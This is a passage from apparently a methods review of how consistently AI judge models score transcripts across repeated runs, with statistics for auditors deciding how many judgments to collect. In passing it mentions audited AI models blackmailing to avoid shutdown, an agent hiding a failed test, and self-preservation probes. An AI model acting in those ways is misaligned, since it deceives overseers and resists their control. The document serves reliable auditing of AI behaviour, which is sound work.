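*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on whole conversations, though from counselling instead of auditing. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each scored 18 simulated Japanese counselling sessions three times. They rated overall quality and four specific skills from 1 to 5, with a separate call for each rating. The researchers used the highest reasoning setting and did not set the temperature.

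The intraclass correlations (ICCs) for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96. The highest and lowest were for two skills from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. "Cultivating change talk" means drawing out a client's arguments for changing, and "softening sustain talk" means responding well to the client's arguments against it. The standard deviations in the table below combine the figures that Kiuchi and colleagues published for three groups of sessions, and the standard errors of measurement (SEMs) are calculated with the formula in the previous section.

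| Judge | Change talk: ICC | Standard deviation | SEM | Sustain talk: ICC | Standard deviation | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 | 1.09 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 were each about as noisy on one skill as on the other, but their ICCs fell by more than half for sustain talk because they gave nearly every session a similar score. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 became noisier, but only by about 0.05 points. The experts who rated the same sessions noticed that the simulated clients rarely argued against changing, so counsellors had little sustain talk to soften and judges had few differences between sessions to detect.

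Gemini's scores for overall quality averaged 4.88 out of 5 and had an ICC of only 0.51, but their SEM was about 0.15 points. They were less noisy than its scores for change talk, even though those had an ICC of 0.94.

With 18 sessions, the study is too small to rank the four models. The 95% interval for the ICC on sustain talk runs from 0.05 to 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.42 to 0.84 for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's other ICCs were 0.93 for partnership, 0.93 for empathy and 0.81 for overall quality. The researchers ran Fable 5 through the coding tool Claude Code and the other three models through developer interfaces, and this difference could also have affected the results.

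On change talk, the ICC for a single human expert was 0.20, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the models, but these figures measure different things. The models' ICCs measure how well each model agreed with itself, while the experts' ICC measures how well 15 people with no joint training on the scale agreed with one another. No expert rated a session twice, so the experts' self-consistency can't be compared with the models'. The ICCs also don't show whose scores were more accurate. All four models scored overall quality higher than the experts did, by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale.

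The effect of similar items is most severe when a judge ranks several versions of the same thing. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert images of tables into web page code and then revise its work seven times. The same model scored the versions from 0 to 100 at temperature zero. Although it gave an identical score in all three repeats 68.6% of the time, its rankings of the versions hardly repeated. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match, was 0.36, and three random rankings would average 0.33.

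Ties may have lowered that figure, since the judge gave the same score to between 38% and 49% of the pairs of differing versions, depending on the dataset. The instability still had practical effects when Kim used the scores to pick the best version of each table. On tables from a mix of documents, such as textbooks and newspapers, the pick was better on average than the first version, but it achieved only 20% to 28% of the improvement possible with a perfect choice. On financial tables, the pick was worse on average than the first version. Over four rounds of scoring of the same versions, this loss ranged from 5.5% to 42.2% of the possible improvement.

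Direct comparisons did not solve the problem. Kim had the judge compare versions two at a time in knockout tournaments, with four different draws for each of 40 tables, and the same version won only 20.5% of the time. These were not pure repeats, since a new draw changes which versions meet. An auditor would have similar trouble picking the worst of several nearly identical transcripts, even with a judge that easily separates flagrant deception from honest conduct.

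### Temperature and reasoning

The lowest coefficients come from Haldar and Hockenmaier, who ran three open models three times each at temperature 0.6. On 761 items from MT-Bench, the judges read two chatbots' conversations and picked the better one or declared a tie. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the items. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs in early experiments and found about the same self-agreement, as expected, because alpha describes the reliability of a single judgment.

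On the same benchmark at temperature zero, Norman and colleagues' judges had a mean reliability of 0.943. Temperature probably explains a good part of this gap, but the two studies also used different models and handled reasoning differently. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning where they could, while Haldar and Hockenmaier asked for an explanation before the verdict, and two of their three judges were reasoning models. Sampled explanations add their own noise, so reasoning may also have contributed to the gap.

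The clearest evidence on temperature comes from comparisons within one study. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100 short completions of sentences such as "When my existence is threatened, I would" for alignment, from 0 to 10. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of each completion's three scores averaged 0.09. When the researchers raised the temperature to 0.3, scores differed from the earlier ones by an average of 0.21 points. Two runs at temperature zero would differ by roughly 0.1, so the noise about doubled but remained very small. This is consistent with the larger rise that Bohacek and colleagues found between temperatures of 0 and 1.

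A low temperature is neither necessary nor sufficient for consistent scores. Kiuchi and colleagues left the temperature at its default and got ICCs of at least 0.84 from every model on change talk, partnership and empathy. Kim set it to zero, and almost a third of the inputs still got different scores. Kim sent the requests through OpenRouter, which routed them to two different Google services. Differences between these services could explain the changes in scores, though Kim could not confirm this.

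Haldar and Hockenmaier tested judges on SummaC, a benchmark of more than 5,000 news summaries that people have labelled as faithful to the original article or not. The majority verdict of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that removing the randomness makes judges less accurate, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the judges always took the likeliest token, their accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than the average of the sampled runs. These drops could be chance, because none was larger than the standard deviation of the same judge's accuracy across sampled runs, which ranged from 0.3 to 2.1 points.

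### Scales and criteria

Exact matches between runs should be rarer on a scale from 0 to 100 than on a choice between two labels, because the judge has more possible scores to choose from. Some results fit this. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had 12 models give binary verdicts on 534 short items, five times each at temperature zero. Agreement between runs was at least 95.54% for each of the 36 combinations of model and prompt.

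Scale length doesn't explain some other results. The two small judges that Tiwari tested used a scale from 0 to 100 and gave the same score all three times for more than 90% of the answers, compared with 68.6% for Kim's judge on a scale of the same length. Qwen3-32B had only three options on MT-Bench, yet it gave three matching verdicts less often than any of those three judges.

One likely reason is that judges do not use every point on a long scale. Kim's instructions described only six scores (0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100), so a judge might rarely choose anything else. Its scores may then change rarely between runs, but by a lot when they do, since neighboring scores on that list are 10 to 25 points apart. The share of exact matches doesn't show how large the changes are, which is a good reason to report the SEM as well.

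The criterion might matter more than the number of options. Biskupski and Kleber's judges answered fairly concrete questions, such as whether an answer contained personal information or instructions for something illegal. Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges also had higher alphas on SummaC, where they checked a summary against its source, than on MT-Bench, where they decided which chatbot was better:

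| Judge | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The difference is in the expected direction for all three judges, but more than the criterion changed. SummaC has two options instead of three, and its prompt specified a number without an explanation. Human raters also disagreed on MT-Bench, with an alpha of only 0.48, so many of the pairs may have been close in quality.

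Haldar and Hockenmaier ran a better test, which kept the items and the scale the same and changed only the criterion. They used SummEval, a set of 1,700 summaries that judges rate from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Scores from Qwen3-32B and the DeepSeek model agreed well across runs on coherence and factual consistency but very poorly on fluency. This counts against the idea that concrete criteria produce stable scores, because fluency meant grammar, spelling, word choice and sentence structure, which seem at least as concrete as coherence. The summaries may have differed little in fluency, which would explain the low alphas in the same way as the low ICCs for sustain talk.

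More detailed instructions did not help much either. Biskupski and Kleber compared a basic prompt with one that spelled out the criteria and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and agreement between runs differed by at most 0.37 percentage points. The basic prompt already gave very stable verdicts, so there was little room for improvement. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests on SummaC, neither worked examples nor a request for step-by-step reasoning made the judges more consistent.

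The results from Bloom are also mixed on whether concrete criteria reduce noise. GPT-5 was noisy when judging whether a model's stated reasoning reflects its real reasons, unsurprisingly, since a judge can only infer this. But it was also noisy when judging self-preservation, which often involves visible actions, such as blackmailing someone to prevent a shutdown. Overall, the evidence for this effect is weaker than one might expect. Concrete criteria may still be worth having because they make it easier to check whether a score is right.

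### Newer and larger judges

Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute Qwen3-32B's better results to its being newer and larger than the other judges. It is newer than Llama 3.1 70B but has less than half as many parameters, so size can't explain the difference between those two. Biskupski and Kleber found that smaller models were often more consistent. Gemma 2 9B, for example, repeated its verdicts more often than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B did. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that simpler models have less room to vary, or that larger ones stay more random at low temperatures.

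Another possible explanation is where the models ran. OpenAI serves GPT-4o to many customers at once, and Thinking Machines Lab showed that batch size can change the rounding. A small open model can run alone on one machine, which makes this variation easier to avoid. Tiwari ran both small judges locally and got nearly constant scores. The explanation works less well for Llama 3.3 70B, which is also an open model.

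Newer models aren't reliably more consistent either. GPT-5 came out after Claude Sonnet 4 and was much noisier on the Bloom transcripts. The 2026 models in the counselling study had SEMs below 0.3 points on the two skills in the table, but the study included no older models for comparison. An auditor who replaces a judge with its successor therefore can't assume the new one will be at least as consistent.

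### The studies side by side

| Study | Material | Scale | Repeats | Agreement of a judge with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Audit transcripts | 1 to 10 | 5 | Claude judges nearly constant, GPT-5 much more variable |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Counselling sessions | 1 to 5 | 3 at the default temperature | ICC of 0.33 to 0.96 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Pairs of chatbot conversations | First, second or tie | 3 at temperature 0.6 | Alpha of 0.27 to 0.56 |
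| Haldar and Hockenmaier | News summaries | Faithful or not | 3 at temperature 0.6 | Alpha of 0.33 to 0.79 |
| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | Sentence completions | 0 to 10 | 3 at temperature 0 | ICC of 0.977, 94% identical |
| Biskupski and Kleber | Short answers and statements | Two labels | 5 at temperature 0 | At least 95.5% agreement |
| Kim | Tables converted from images | 0 to 100 | 3 at temperature 0 | 68.6% identical |
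| Tiwari | Answers from a small model | 0 to 100 | 3 | 92.3% and 97.3% identical |

The last column can't be used to rank the judges, because any judge's ICC is higher when the items it scores vary widely. Claude Haiku 4.5's ICC of 0.977 is far above Fable 5's 0.46 on sustain talk, but Fable 5 scored sessions that barely differed, whereas the researchers chose Haiku's 100 completions so that about a third had low scores, a third middling scores and a third high scores.

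Agreement percentages are also hard to compare, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how often a judge flags content. Biskupski and Kleber used data balanced between acceptable and unacceptable content, so 95.54% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.91. If a judge flagged only 3% of transcripts, as might happen in an audit of a well-behaved model, the same agreement would give a kappa of about 0.23.

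Comparing judges within a study is safer. GPT-5 was clearly noisier than the Claude judges on Bloom's transcripts, and Llama 3.1 70B was the least consistent of Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges on both SummaC and MT-Bench. Even these rankings can depend on the criterion, since Llama was the most consistent of the three on fluency.

High self-agreement in this column also does not show whether other judges would give similar scores. When GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same 100 completions, their scores differed by an average of 2.27 points, roughly twenty times the difference between two runs of Haiku at temperature zero. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the completions, compared with 39% for Haiku.

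### Which transcripts get unstable scores

When judges score the same stored text again, a few items often account for most of the variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94 of its 100 completions the same score all three times. The standard deviation averaged 0.09 points across all 100, so it must have averaged about 1.5 points for the other six, which happens when one of the three scores is around three points away from the other two. A single score would be badly misleading for a few completions, but an auditor who saw only the overall average would think Haiku's scores were accurate to a tenth of a point. Bohacek and colleagues' sycophancy scores had the same pattern at a temperature of 0.5.

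The unstable items are probably those on which the judge has good reasons for more than one score. In Tamba's tests, verdicts changed on items near the border between pass and fail. GPT-5's scores on Bloom's transcripts were noisier when the average score was higher, which fits this explanation because a transcript with some evidence of misconduct gives the judge more to weigh than one with none. The few large disagreements between Claude Opus 4.1 and Bloom's human labels involved technical transcripts or borderline behaviour. The judge seems likely to disagree with itself on those transcripts too, although its disagreements with humans don't show this.

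When Gupta and colleagues re-ran whole suites five times, the self-preservation results varied the most. They attribute this partly to GPT-5, which judged that suite, and partly to the greater variance of longer interactions. Each re-run produced new conversations, so this doesn't show that judges are less consistent when they read long transcripts.

The same caution applies to the scenarios with middling averages, whose scores varied most when the researchers re-ran them. The audited model may have behaved differently each time, or the judge may have given different scores to much the same behaviour. The auditor can find out which by having the judge rescore the stored transcripts.

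## How many times should each transcript be judged?

The answer depends on how noisy the judge is on that transcript and on what the auditor wants to do with the result. Four judgments may be enough to place a score within a point, whereas a verdict on a borderline transcript can still be uncertain after 25. (Figures computed over many transcripts need far fewer repeats of each one.)

### The error of an average

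As the first section noted, the average of $k$ independent repeats has noise variance $\sigma^2/k$. This is because independent variances add up, so the sum of the scores has variance $k\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{k\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

The standard error of the average is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, and halving it takes four times as many judgments. If the auditor wants the average to lie within $h$ points of the transcript's expected score 95% of the time, the number of judgments is roughly

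$$k = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{h}\right)^2$$

For the agent that hid a failed test, the noise variance was 0.8, so a margin of one point requires four judgments and a margin of half a point requires 13. These figures are approximate because 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which a handful of whole-number scores only roughly follows.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

An auditor who wants to put transcripts in order of severity cares about the noise relative to the differences between transcripts. As the section on agreement explained, the reliability of a single score is $\rho = \sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma^2)$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the transcripts' expected scores. Averaging $k$ scores leaves $\sigma_t^2$ alone and divides the noise by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

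$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma^2/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Stanford AIMS Lab uses it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer. Here the repeats take the place of the extra test questions. Solving for $k$ gives the number of judgments needed to reach a target reliability $\rho^*$:

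$$k = \frac{\rho^*(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-\rho^*)}$$

For a target of 0.90 this simplifies to $9(1-\rho)/\rho$, rounded up:

| Judge and material | Reliability of one score | Judgments needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, chatbot answers | 0.58 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chatbot answers | 0.77 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, sentence completions | 0.977 | 1 |

The figures for the two OpenAI models come from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, and the figure for Haiku comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. One or two readings were also enough in Sunkavalli's essay-scoring audit.

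The number of judgments needed, like the reliability coefficient, depends on how much the transcripts vary. The two OpenAI models scored answers that nearly all deserved a 9 or a 10, and their average noise variance was about 0.36. With the same noise, one judgment would have a reliability of 0.95 on transcripts spread across the scale with a variance of 7.2. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of how counsellors softened sustain talk had a reliability of 0.33. Reaching 0.90 would take 19 judgments per session, even though the noise in a single score was only about a quarter of a point. An auditor in that position should probably accept that the sessions are nearly tied and not pay for 18 more judgments of each.

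### When repeats are not independent

Both formulas assume that each repeat has the same expected score and the same noise variance. Above all, they assume that repeats of a transcript are independent. If the noise on any two repeats has a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,r\sigma^2$$

The last term does not shrink as $k$ grows. With $\sigma^2$ at 0.8 and $r$ at 0.2, five repeats leave a variance of 0.29, compared with 0.16 if the repeats were independent. Even an unlimited number of repeats would not reduce the variance below 0.16.

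This correlation can arise when the provider returns a stored answer instead of running the judge again, when the auditor reuses a random seed, or when all the repeats run within the same few minutes on the same servers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran judges ten times without blocking stored answers and warns that the measured instability is therefore a lower bound. Adding unique text to each prompt, as in the Bloom test, prevents the reuse of stored answers.

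Even independent repeats can share a systematic error, and voting is no better than averaging at removing it.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how far repeated votes by one judge share their errors. They sampled votes at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons with known answers. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. With one, three and five votes, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. (Independent votes would have made it worse, at about 43%, because a majority amplifies the errors of a judge that is wrong more often than right.)

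### Majority votes

When the judge returns a verdict instead of a score, the auditor can take the verdict that most repeats favour. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible runs would give the more common verdict. With an odd number of independent repeats, the chance that the majority recovers it is the binomial probability of getting more than half:

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

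| Share of runs favouring the verdict | 1 judgment | 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A few repeats are enough to settle the verdict when the judge is consistent, but those transcripts hardly need repeating. Closer splits take many more. If the judge gives the same verdict 60% of the time, it takes about 65 judgments for a majority vote to recover that verdict with 95% probability. At 55% it takes about 270, and by then the auditor has learned that the judge has almost no preference.

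An odd number of judgments is more efficient than an even number. If a coin toss settles ties, a majority vote of four judgments recovers the verdict exactly as often as a vote of three.

### Fifty trials per question

The most detailed test of repeated verdicts is *The Coin Flip Judge?*, in which Abel Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of chatbot answers to 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, ethics and roleplay. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so the comparisons were harder than most real ones.

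On average, 13.6% of trials differed from a judge's most common verdict on the task. To see how many trials an auditor would need, Yagubyan repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 50 trials and checked whether each sample's majority verdict matched that of all 50. One trial matched 86.6% of the time, about three trials reached 90%, and 11 reached 95%.

The figure of 11 is an average over very different tasks. If every task had a flip rate of 13.6%, three trials would be enough for 95%. The median flip rate was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and for each judge, about three quarters of the flips came from eight of the 29 tasks. On the 14 tasks where the two judges' average flip rate was below 10%, three trials reached 95%. On the other 15, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%.

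Eleven trials are therefore more than most tasks need, but too few for the rest. GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46% on one coding task and one maths task. If that is its true rate, 11 trials would recover the more common verdict only about 61% of the time, and reaching 95% would take over 400 trials. Even the 50-trial verdict is unreliable on such tasks, since another 50 trials could easily produce the opposite majority.

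Yagubyan also reports a "pairwise–pointwise gap". The judges often picked a clear winner although their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points (GPT-4o-mini) or 0.36 points (GPT-4.1-mini), and the difference was not statistically significant. But the significance test compared the two sets of answers across all the tasks, so differences in opposite directions cancelled out, and a difference on a single task can still be real. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 between repeats, so detecting a difference of 0.36 takes about 22 scores per answer, and detecting a difference of 0.19 takes about 77. Yagubyan had 50 scores per answer, which is enough for the larger difference but not the smaller one.

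Running more trials under one prompt does not reduce the variation that comes from changing the prompt. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt and ran ten of the tasks 20 times under each version, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and the second version also told the judge to think step by step, so the prompts were not quite equivalent. The two judges also reached different majority verdicts on 7 of the 29 tasks.

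### Flips that come from the order

Yagubyan randomised which answer came first in each trial. This helps make the verdict fair, but it means the flip rate mixes order effects with sampling noise. A deterministic judge that always chose the first answer would flip in about half of the trials.

The same problem affects the results at temperature zero. Yagubyan ran each comparison ten more times at that setting, apparently still in random order. The flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching on the provider's servers, but order effects could explain some or all of them. For GPT-4.1-mini, the flips came from only 7 of the 29 tasks, and one task had a flip rate of 50%, which could occur if the judge always preferred the same position.

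The test does not show how large the position bias was. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan treats this as a preference for whichever answer came first, but it more likely reflects a preference for one model's writing. If "A" meant the first position, a judge that consistently preferred one answer would have said "A" in about half of its trials and had a flip rate near 50%. Most flip rates were close to zero, so "A" probably refers to a particular answer.

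Ayyagari avoided this mixture by keeping the order fixed, so any flips must be run-to-run noise. Four judges on Google's cloud platform, set to temperature zero, compared ten models' answers with a baseline ten times each. The flip rate, measured here as the share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini's rate in Yagubyan's main test would be about 18% instead of 13.3%.

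The noise was again concentrated in a small share of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on only about 13% of comparisons, but in that group, two runs of the same comparison disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari advises at least five runs per judge. Five runs would give an auditor very little new information about Haiku's verdicts, and they would not settle many of Gemini's unstable ones, about half of which split 7 to 3 or closer on one of the benchmarks.

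Yagubyan recommends at least ten trials at temperature zero with random order, but the estimate of 11 trials behind this advice comes from temperature 1. If a judge is almost deterministic at temperature zero, ten trials mostly repeat the same two orders, and one judgment in each order would provide nearly the same information.

### Combining the repeats

An auditor with five judgments of a transcript can combine them by taking the average, the median or a majority vote. The average suits a published score because it uses all the information and its error is easy to calculate. The median is safer if the judge, or the software that reads its output, occasionally produces a wildly wrong score. With an odd number of repeats, the median also always agrees with the majority verdict, because it reaches the threshold exactly when most of the scores do. The average can fall on the other side of the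 threshold from the majority, as it did for the agent that hid the failed test.

For verdicts, the auditor can also choose how many of the five judgments it takes to flag a transcript. Suppose that one judgment flags 70% of transcripts that contain misconduct and 2% of those that don't. If the five judgments are independent, the chance that at least one flags a transcript is

$$1-(1-0.70)^5 = 99.8\%$$

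with misconduct and

$$1-(1-0.02)^5 = 9.6\%$$

without it. The table below gives the same figures for other rules. It also shows what happens if the errors have a correlation of 0.7, near the top of the range that Yang and colleagues found for the MiniMax models.

| Rule | Misconduct flagged, independent errors | Innocent flagged, independent errors | Misconduct flagged, correlated errors | Innocent flagged, correlated errors |
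|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 70% | 2% | 70% | 2% |
| Any of five | 99.8% | 9.6% | 82% | 3.4% |
| At least two of five | 97% | 0.4% | 76% | 2.4% |
| Majority of five | 84% | under 0.01% | 71% | 1.9% |
| All five | 17% | almost 0% | 56% | 0.9% |

Suppose ten of 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct and each is judged five times with independent errors. Flagging a transcript if any of the five judgments flags it finds essentially all ten, but also flags about 95 transcripts without misconduct. Requiring a majority finds eight or nine and produces hardly any false alarms. Requiring two of five finds nearly all ten with about four false alarms, which seems the best tradeoff if people will read whatever the judge flags. A majority makes more sense if no one will check the verdict.

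Correlated errors remove most of these gains. The columns on the right use the beta-binomial distribution, as Yang and colleagues do, which lets the chance of a flag vary between transcripts. At a correlation of 0.7, a judge flags most transcripts with misconduct nearly every time and misses many of the others nearly every time, so five judgments contain little more information than one. In the extreme case, where the judge always flags 70% of the transcripts with misconduct and never flags the other 30%, every rule flags 70%.

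Yang and colleagues found that formulas assuming independent votes mispredicted the accuracy of majority votes on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for the beta-binomial model, which accounts for the correlation between votes. The researchers estimated that correlation from the same votes, which partly guarantees a good fit. An auditor needs transcripts with known answers to estimate the correlation.

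The auditor should choose the rule for combining judgments before seeing the scores and use the same rule for every model compared, because elicitation rates under different rules can't be compared. If a judge would flag each of 100 transcripts in 40% of runs, a single judgment per transcript would flag about 40 of them, a majority vote of 11 judgments would flag about 25, and a rule requiring only one flag in five judgments would flag about 92.

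### Repeating only where it helps

Since a few transcripts account for most of the instability, judging each one the same number of times is inefficient. The simplest improvement is to stop once further judgments can't change the result, which doesn't reduce accuracy. If the auditor plans to take the majority of five verdicts, the judge can stop once three agree. An innocent transcript with a 2% chance of being flagged each time then takes 3.1 judgments on average instead of five. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) describes related methods that stop once enough answers agree.

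Stopping earlier than that is risky even when every verdict so far agrees. After five identical verdicts, the judge might still give the opposite verdict in up to 45% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. After ten, the limit is 26%.

Other schemes move judgments from stable transcripts to unstable ones. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, aim to make the worst error in any item's average score as small as possible. If the noise variances were known, the best number of judgments for item $i$ out of a total budget $B$ would be

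$$n_i = B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose four transcripts have noise variances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, and the auditor can collect 20 judgments in total. Judging each transcript five times would give the noisiest one a standard error of 0.57. With the formula, the transcripts get 1, 1, 2 and 16 judgments instead, and each has a standard error of 0.32.

The true variances are unknown, so the method first has every item judged equally often to estimate them. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 chatbot answers with two small judges, drawing from 30 stored ratings of each answer. With 50,000 judgments, the method reached about the same worst-case error as equal allocation with 100,000.

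That halving is less useful for audits than it sounds, because the method used about 20 judgments per answer on the initial estimates alone, more than most audits could make per answer in total. When the researchers cut this to about 11, the advantage had disappeared by 50,000 judgments. One likely reason is that the method stops revisiting any item whose early scores happen to match, because it estimates that item's variance as zero. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different costs and noise levels.

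An auditor who only needs verdicts can save more judgments by ignoring noise far from the threshold. If the threshold is 7, a transcript gets the same verdict whether it deserves a 1 or a 3. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that directs each new trial to the item where it should most reduce uncertainty about how many items lie above a threshold. Each trial repeats the whole evaluation, including the evaluated model's answer, but the same method works for repeated judgments of stored transcripts.

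For a transcript that the judge has flagged in $r$ of $n$ repeats, the method describes the unknown long-run share of flags $\theta$ with a beta distribution. If every share was equally plausible at the start, this is

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1+r,\; 1+n-r)$$

If a judge flags a transcript in three of five runs, there is a 66% probability that it would flag the transcript in more than half of all runs. If it flags the transcript in all five, the probability is 98%. The next judgment should therefore go to the transcript with three flags.

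On MT-Bench, Kher and colleagues needed less than half as many trials as with equal allocation. They gained little on a set of harmful requests that a model almost always refused, because nearly all the items behaved alike. The gain may also be small in an audit of a well-behaved model, where only a few transcripts come near the threshold.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the range of plausible values is narrow enough. In nine trials of about 200 items, with ten planned repeats per item, it saved 57% to 97% of the work and changed the overall score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trials repeated the evaluated model's answers, not the judgments. The largest savings came from settling the overall score early. In one trial, the tool stopped after 54 of 2,000 planned runs and left most of the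 200 items with no result, which is fine for a benchmark score but doesn't help an auditor who needs a verdict on each transcript.

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool makes the range of plausible values five times wider, so it keeps testing for longer. Without this adjustment, a run of failures would make the estimate look certain, and testing might end before a rare success appeared. Audits should copy the adjustment because an auditor looking for rare misconduct faces the same risk.

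For most audits, a two-stage scheme is probably enough. The judge scores every transcript twice, and the auditor then has it judge a transcript eight more times if the average is close to the threshold. With a noise variance of 0.8, the average of two scores has a standard error of 0.63, so "close" should mean within about 1.2 points. It's better to base this range on the judge's typical noise than on the spread of a transcript's own two scores, because two matching scores would give a noise estimate of zero. If 40 of 300 transcripts fall in this range, the scheme takes 920 judgments, compared with 3,000 for judging every transcript ten times.

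Some transcripts will remain undecided. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper ways to run benchmarks, notes that near-ties can use up almost the whole budget. It suggests continuing to test, abstaining or asking for human review when a stopping rule isn't met. If ten judgments of a transcript split evenly, a human reader seems a better use of money than another ten judgments.

### Re-judging only the flagged transcripts

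Double-checking only the transcripts that the judge has flagged, because those might lead to an accusation, biases the elicitation rate downwards. It removes false alarms but can't recover anything the judge missed.

Suppose an audit has 200 borderline transcripts, and the judge would flag each of the first 100 in 40% of runs and each of the other 100 in 60%. A single pass flags 40 from the first group and 60 from the second, or 100 in total. The auditor then re-judges those 100 and keeps only the flags that the judge repeats, which leaves 16 and 36, or 52 in total. The count has nearly halved, although neither the audited model nor the judge has changed. If the auditor re-judges flags for one model but not for another, the re-judged model will look much safer than it is.

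Scores that reach a threshold are also biased upward. The judge in the earlier example gives a transcript a 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Its scores that reach a threshold of 7 average 7.33, but new judgments of the same transcript average 7. An auditor who didn't expect this drop might think the judge had become more lenient.

Re-judging transcripts on both sides of the threshold avoids most of the problem if the final verdict uses only the new judgments. The auditor can also keep the elicitation rate from the first pass and use the extra judgments only for claims about particular transcripts. Standard confidence intervals assume that the number of repeats was fixed in advance, so they can mislead when earlier scores determine which transcripts are judged again. Kher and colleagues point out that their Bayesian estimates remain valid in this case.

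### Repeats by purpose

The figures below assume independent repeats and, where they depend on the noise, a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale.

| Purpose | Judgments per transcript | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A mean score over hundreds of transcripts | 1, plus repeats on a sample | Most of the noise averages out across transcripts |
| Measuring a judge's noise | 5 to 10, on a sample | Fewer repeats miss many unstable transcripts |
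| Ordering transcripts with a reliability of 0.90 | $9(1-\rho)/\rho$, from 1 to 7 for the three judges above | Spearman–Brown formula |
| One transcript's score to within a point | 4 | Standard error of an average |
| One transcript's score to within half a point | 13 | Standard error of an average |
| A verdict when about 90% of runs agree | 3 | The majority recovers it 97% of the time |
| A verdict when about 60% of runs agree | 11 to 25, then a human reader | The majority recovers it only 75% to 85% of the time |
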